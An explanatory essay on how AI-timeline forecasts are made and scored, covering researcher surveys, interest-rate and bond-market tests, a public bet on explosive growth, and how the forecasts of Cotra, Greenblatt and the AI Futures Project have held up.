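The dates AI researchers give in surveys depend heavily on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

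An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap between the two forecasts, because both questions told people to ignore adoption and consider only what would be feasible, though some may have overlooked that instruction. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right, but the gap also appeared in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in that survey put the automation of all occupations 122 years away, far later than the automation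 of all tasks.

The dates also depend on whether respondents were asked for probabilities or years. Half gave the probability of a milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the years by which its probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. For the question about tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance within 34 years, by 2057, and the second group's within 17 years, by 2040. One plausible reason is that a list ending at 50 years makes 50 years seem a natural length of time to consider. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so the 2047 date is partly a result of their choice to give both halves equal weight.

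Opinions also changed quickly after the release of ChatGPT. The forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Sarma and colleagues note that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many researchers take human-level AI this century seriously, but poor evidence for any particular decade.

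### The case for several decades

Some people expect explosive growth but think it is decades away. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do all remote work by around 2045. Most of the economists in the survey, by contrast, expect even very capable AI to change growth only a little.

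They argue that over the previous decade or so, huge increases in computing power brought a few major advances, such as playing complex games, using language and reasoning through problems. A remote worker needs several other abilities, including staying on course through a long project and learning on the job. If each also needs a huge increase in computing power, the wait could be long, because companies can't keep raising their spending at the recent pace much beyond 2030.

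Suppose each ability that AI still lacks takes a thousandfold increase in training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the first ability would arrive in spring 2031. If growth then slowed to twofold a year, each further ability would take another ten years. Someone who thinks one ability is missing would therefore forecast 2031, and someone who thinks three are missing would forecast 2051.

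People who expect the change within a few years either think fewer abilities are missing or think automated researchers will find them without so much extra computing power. The AI Futures Project, which expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, takes the second view. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that research can advance so far ahead of the economy. They compared speaking of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion", since engines were only one of many things that had to improve together.

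Events since then have weakened part of their case. One ability they said AI lacked was staying on course through long tasks, and METR's time horizons rose from one hour to 27 hours between February 2025 and November 2026. Training compute growing at its usual rate would have increased only about 17-fold in that time. But these horizons are measured on software tasks with checkable answers, and AI's poor results at choosing research directions fit the view that it still lacks other abilities.

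### What should interest rates show?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using real interest rates (rates after inflation) to infer when investors expect transformative AI. Someone who expects ten times her present income in 2040 would rather borrow now than save, because the money will matter less to her when she repays it. If many people think like this, lenders become scarce and real rates rise. Rates would also rise if people feared extinction, since nobody needs savings after it, so the test works whether investors are optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

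In the simplest model, the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *g* is the growth of consumption per person, *ρ* is how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and *σ* measures how willing they are to let their consumption vary over time. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Chow and colleagues found in data from many countries that a one-point rise in expected growth goes with an average rise of about half a point in real rates. Even with that weaker relationship, 30 percent growth would mean rates of about 16 percent.

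Actual rates were far below that. At the end of 2022, the ten-year real rate was 1.6 percent in the United States and slightly negative in Britain. In their original forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were also low, and concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or markets are badly mistaken. They prefer bonds to shares for this test because faster growth has an unclear effect on share prices. It raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to value them.

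The test is much less sensitive to a moderate chance of explosive growth than to a certainty of it. Suppose investors give a probability *p* that, before a bond matures in *T* years, growth will make them so rich that the repayment is worth almost nothing to them. They will then pay only 1 − *p* of the usual price, which raises the yearly rate by

−ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

| Chance of an explosion before the bond matures | Rise in the 10-year rate | Rise in the 30-year rate |
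|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16 points | 5.4 points |

A 20 percent chance of a growth explosion within 30 years would add less than a percentage point to long-term interest rates, and ordinary changes in government borrowing or the number of retired people could easily hide that. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that bond investors don't consider an explosion nearly certain, but weak evidence that they consider it very unlikely.

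Several objections concern the link between growth and saving, and the most important is risk. Suppose a worker has an even chance of becoming ten times richer in 15 years or losing half her income to automation. On average she will be about five times richer. But she will need money far more if her income falls, so in the simple model with *σ* at 1 she wants to save slightly more than if she expected no change. If most savers are in her position, the approach of transformative AI could lower interest rates.

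Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing", since people get richer partly by having more of the same goods and partly by having new ones. A tenth television is worth little, but people may save a lot for a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to their lives. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, and that the link could also break if people cared only about having more than their neighbours, but in either case fear of extinction would still raise rates.

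### How bonds respond to AI news

Real interest rates have risen since 2020, which could be an early sign of faster growth. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that many estimates of America's natural real rate, the rate once temporary shocks have faded, have gone up by about one percentage point. If AI were behind the increase, rates should have risen in the three days around each major AI release. Instead, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over those periods. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it, so most of the rise remains unexplained.

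Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the same pattern around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier. Under the test, yields should have risen after those releases.

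Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. If the effects of all 30 releases added up, investors would have cut their growth forecasts by 1.5 percentage points because AI was improving, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. Good news about AI may enrich shareholders while ordinary savers worry about their wages, or it may enrich people who save most of what they gain. It could also make government debt safer by raising future tax revenue.

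Yields may depend on who gets the gains from AI. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares releases of models that anyone can download with releases of models that companies keep closed. According to Andrews and Farboodi, yields rise around open releases and fall around closed ones. That would make sense if investors expect open models to spread their benefits more widely, though there are few releases of either kind to compare.

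These studies suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI, but they also undermine the use of interest rates to predict when AI will transform the economy. If good news about AI can push rates down, low rates might mean that investors expect little change, or that they expect a great deal of change and worry about who will benefit. Federal Reserve officials also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates. Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate because firms will borrow to invest, while Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, thinks AI will hold down inflation and allow lower rates.

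### A bet at four to one

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of a bet that five people made on the social network X in August. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, US output per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15 percent above its highest quarterly level from at least a year earlier. Otherwise, Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win. Moll's own baseline is 4 to 5 percent growth. The bet counts only humans as part of the population, even if official statistics later include AI systems.

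The fast-growth side staked $60,000 in total against $240,000. If *p* is the chance of such a year, that side expects to win $240,000 × *p* and to lose $60,000 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when

4*p* = 1 − *p*

which gives *p* = 1/5, or 20 percent. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher should want the fast-growth side, and anyone who thinks it is lower should want the other.

The 20 percent therefore only separates the two sides' estimates, and it need not match what any of the bettors believes. MacAskill could think the chance is 60 percent and Moll 1 percent, and both would be happy with the odds. In a large market, people who thought the price was wrong would keep trading until it moved. Here, the five bettors agreed on one set of odds for three private bets, so nobody else's opinion can change the figure. Ho put up $200,000 of the $240,000.

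The odds are also harder to interpret because the fast-growth side wins only if the world is getting much richer, when an extra dollar may matter less. If a dollar is worth half as much to them then, they need the chance of fast growth to be at least one third to break even. For the same reason, losing would hurt Ho and Moll less, so they could accept the bet even if they thought the chance was 30 percent. The stakes rise with inflation, but that doesn't solve this problem. MacAskill has partly avoided it because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other extreme risks, which might need the money more in such a world.

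No money is held in escrow, so the winners must trust the losers to pay, and some of the five may value the publicity as much as the money. The bet is useful mainly because it will produce a clear result. The fast-growth side could win as soon as the official figures show a qualifying quarter. Otherwise the other side wins in early 2034, when the government publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033.

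## How accurate have dated forecasts been so far?

The bet could run until early 2034, but the dates in some older AI forecasts have already passed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, which was wrong, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s. All three compared computers with the human brain, as Cotra's biological anchors later did. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates look much better now than they did for most of the past 25 years, but nobody can score them before the end of the decade. Because the predicted dates span 30 years, at least one forecast was always likely to look accurate.

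Surveys are a fairer test, because nobody can pick the respondents after the outcome is known. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2016, thought only one existing survey had chosen its experts well. In that survey, published in 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists when machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10 percent chance by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. Machines could not do most jobs by 2024, but an event with a 10 percent chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so this is almost no evidence about whether 2050 is a good guess. Muehlhauser himself confidently predicted that such AI would not arrive within ten years, and he was right.

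### Milestones that AI has reached

More forecasts of narrower milestones can already be checked. Grace's surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 asked about the same 32 tasks. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers in 2023. The table lists the nine tasks he counted as done in both gradings.

| Task | Done | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
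| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than in training | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer factual questions that are easy to look up | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–27 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
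| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

On these nine tasks, the 2016 forecasts were on average 1.6 years too late and the 2022 forecasts 5.7 years too late, even though the 2022 group had six more years of evidence. It gave future dates for three tasks that AI had already done. ChatGPT did five more about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

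Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever year it is. The two surveys were six years apart, so if a task is achieved one year after the second, someone who answered "six years" both times will have been nearly right in the first survey and five years off in the second. Between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if everyone had repeated the same number of years. Muehlhauser had noticed a similar drift in published forecasts of human-level AI, in which the predicted date seemed to move about a year later every year.

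The 2022 group's record is not quite as bad as it looks. None of their median dates was earlier than 2024, so the only errors that could show up in 2023 were tasks arriving earlier than forecast. That doesn't excuse the size of the errors, since the researchers had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10 percent chance of arriving when they did.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. Researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066 in the first survey and in 2037 in the second. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991, in October 2026. Other forecasts were too early. The 2016 group expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or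 2022, but it had done neither by 2023. The order in which researchers expected AI to master the tasks had almost no correlation with the actual order, which makes their forecasts a poor guide to which tasks will hold back the economy longest.

### Do skilled forecasters do better?

People who practise forecasting have done better, at least over short periods. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 0.88 points on AI questions and 1.25 points on all questions. The margin may be smaller for AI because AI is harder to forecast or because the site's questions about it were harder.

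In a larger test, Epoch AI scored 2025 forecasts from 421 people who had answered a survey by the AI Digest. Most of them were fairly junior, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
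| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 raised the best scores to 24 percent on FrontierMath and 72 percent on SWE-Bench around the time people were answering, so the forecasts for those two benchmarks are less impressive than they look. The benchmark forecasts were still good overall, though some were too high and others too low.

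Revenue was much harder to predict. The survey's starting figure was a few months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to $19 billion at most, even from the correct starting figure. It grew 4.8-fold. Cotra, who came third of the 421, predicted about $17 billion.

The survey also gives little reason to favor early or late dates for human-level AI, because people who expected it by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. A forecaster can expect fast progress on tests and still think, as Erdil does, that the tests have little to do with most jobs, and correct forecasts of test scores won't settle whether that view is right.

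Forecasters outside such surveys can choose their own questions, which makes their records hard to compare. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Whether that is a good record depends on how bold the forecasts were.

### Cotra's 24 hours

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that by the end of the year, METR's longest reported 50 percent time horizon would be 24 hours. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would give slightly under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because the recent trend might be faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

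By 5 March she thought the forecast was already much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. She also pointed to AI agents that had built a web browser and a compiler from precise instructions, work that would have taken people weeks or months. Her new year-end guess was more than 100 hours.

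In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, which makes the January forecast look very accurate and the March correction look too high. Going from 27 hours to 100 takes 1.9 doublings, or almost seven months at the current pace.

Cotra had to correct her forecast using a very uncertain estimate. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also suggested that errors in the human task times could make the best models' horizons about 30 percent too long, and could not rule out 60 percent. Those corrections would cut a 12-hour horizon to 8.4 or 4.8 hours, and the lower figure is no better than the January record.

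The verdict on Cotra's forecast could still change, because METR's November tasks are new and 27 hours on them may not equal 27 hours on the tasks she had in mind. She had also said that by the end of the year METR would struggle to write tasks long enough to measure AI, and in June METR could not find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 on the hardest software tasks it had.

In January, Cotra listed things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by December. One was writing a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. That prediction looks wrong after this autumn's proofs. She expected about one in five of the predictions on her list to fail.

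### Greenblatt's slower year

Seven months before Cotra's March revision, Greenblatt had moved his forecast in the opposite direction, toward later dates. He had thought AI might improve very fast in 2025, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that this hadn't happened. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, against a long-run average of 210, but the faster pace could have come from a single jump when OpenAI released o3. He lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to 15 percent, and by the start of 2033 from 50 to 45 percent.

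Greenblatt also expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years, reaching two working weeks around the start of 2028. That path implies a horizon of about 15 hours in November 2026, and METR's figure of 27 hours is nearly five months ahead of it. The eight-hour horizon he had thought possible in August 2025 arrived about six months late, with Opus 4.6. His update was sensible given the evidence he had, but the period in which METR thinks Anthropic's progress doubled began two months later.

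Greenblatt later revised his forecast towards faster progress and identified a different mistake. He had expected AI's horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times its horizon on METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the ratio at around 20. Horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a 240-hour horizon on the easily checked tasks and a four- to six-hour horizon on the company tasks. A forecast that the model would reach a 100-hour horizon could therefore be right or badly wrong, depending on which tasks were used to measure it.

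In March 2025, Anthropic told the American government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt explained his scepticism in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The date is almost here, and people who are impressed by AI's mathematics may judge the forecast differently from people who look at AI's choice of research problems.

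### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions in unusual detail. The table gives median dates for two milestones, the Top-Expert-Dominating AI and the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Expert-beating AI: Kokotajlo | Expert-beating AI: Lifland | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo | Automated Coder: Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
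| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | | | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some newspapers made the first delay look larger than it was. AI 2027 was named after the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, but his median was already 2028 when it came out, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained. The two dates can differ because a long tail of late dates pulls the median later without changing the most likely year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old most likely year with the new median, which made a delay of two or three years look like almost four.

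The forecasters moved their dates later partly because of new evidence. Kokotajlo broadly accepted Greenblatt's case that 2025 had been slower than the fast scenarios, and Lifland took account of METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. But the forecasters say improvements to their model changed their views more than new data did. Lifland moved from 2033 to 2035 because of early results from the new model.

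Kokotajlo's forecast changed in April 2026 mainly because of new data. He and his colleagues added results for newly tested models and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Part of that reduction came from METR's revised test, which showed a faster trend for models that already existed. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder, a judgment prompted by a new model. This accounts for about six of the roughly 18 months by which his date moved.

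In August, the forecasters added coding speed and revenue to the model and changed what they were forecasting. Their earlier forecasts were unclear about whether governments or companies might slow AI down. Since August, they have assumed that everyone goes as fast as is technically feasible, which can make a forecast earlier even without new evidence about AI.

In November, Lifland and colleagues switched their main forecast to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which they now expect in 2027. Kokotajlo's date for that milestone is about a year or more earlier than in August, when he put it around the end of 2028. The change is easy to miss because his August date for the Automated Coder was also in 2027. The main reason for the earlier date was the data in METR's report on Anthropic.

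The group now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform experts before 2028, which puts Kokotajlo roughly back where he was in April 2025. Each revision in between responded to evidence or errors that the earlier forecast had missed, but the revisions largely cancelled out, so a single quarter's change deserves little weight.

AI Futures Project also checks events against its own AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70 to 90 percent. The estimate depends on how the scenario is scored. For example, METR's time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a path from the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the path on the published graph, which contained an error.

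### Can anyone score the economic forecasts?

Among the forecasts that have been scored, the most relevant to the economy are about AI companies. AI 2027 predicted that its leading company would be earning $18 billion a year by late 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also predicted a valuation of $500 billion by June 2025, which OpenAI reached in October. Hardly any dated forecasts of AI's effect on growth, productivity or jobs have come due. Roodman's curve comes closest to having failed a test, because the world economy has grown much more slowly than the curve implies.

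Most of the other forecasts cover periods that haven't finished. The forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025 to 2029 can't be scored until 2030. Even then, the scores may not show which group understands AI best, since the economists, AI experts and superforecasters all gave the same median. Two people can make the same forecast for 2027 even if one expects explosive growth in 2033 and the other expects it never to happen.

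Forecasts of AI's contribution are even harder to score, because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without AI. If output grows by 2.8 percent in 2027, AI may have added half a percentage point to growth that would otherwise have been 2.3 percent, or it may have added nothing.

The researchers surveyed in 2022 gave dates for the nine tasks in the table that were on average almost six years too late, but the same error may not apply to forecasts of the second phase. The tasks that arrived early were mostly about language, code and games, while laundry was late. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics fits this pattern.

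Forecast errors about AI can also be large but still small relative to national output. The 421 forecasters missed the combined revenue of three companies by $14 billion, which was almost half the true figure but only about 0.05% of the American economy.

The date of the second phase, when growth takes off, also depends on the delay after capable AI arrives, which a forecaster can misjudge separately. Suppose she expects capable AI in 2040 and growth to take off ten years later, in 2050. If the AI arrives in 2030 and the delay is ten years, growth will take off in 2040. If firms and builders need 20 years instead, growth will take off in 2050 as she predicted, even though both of her estimates were wrong by a decade.
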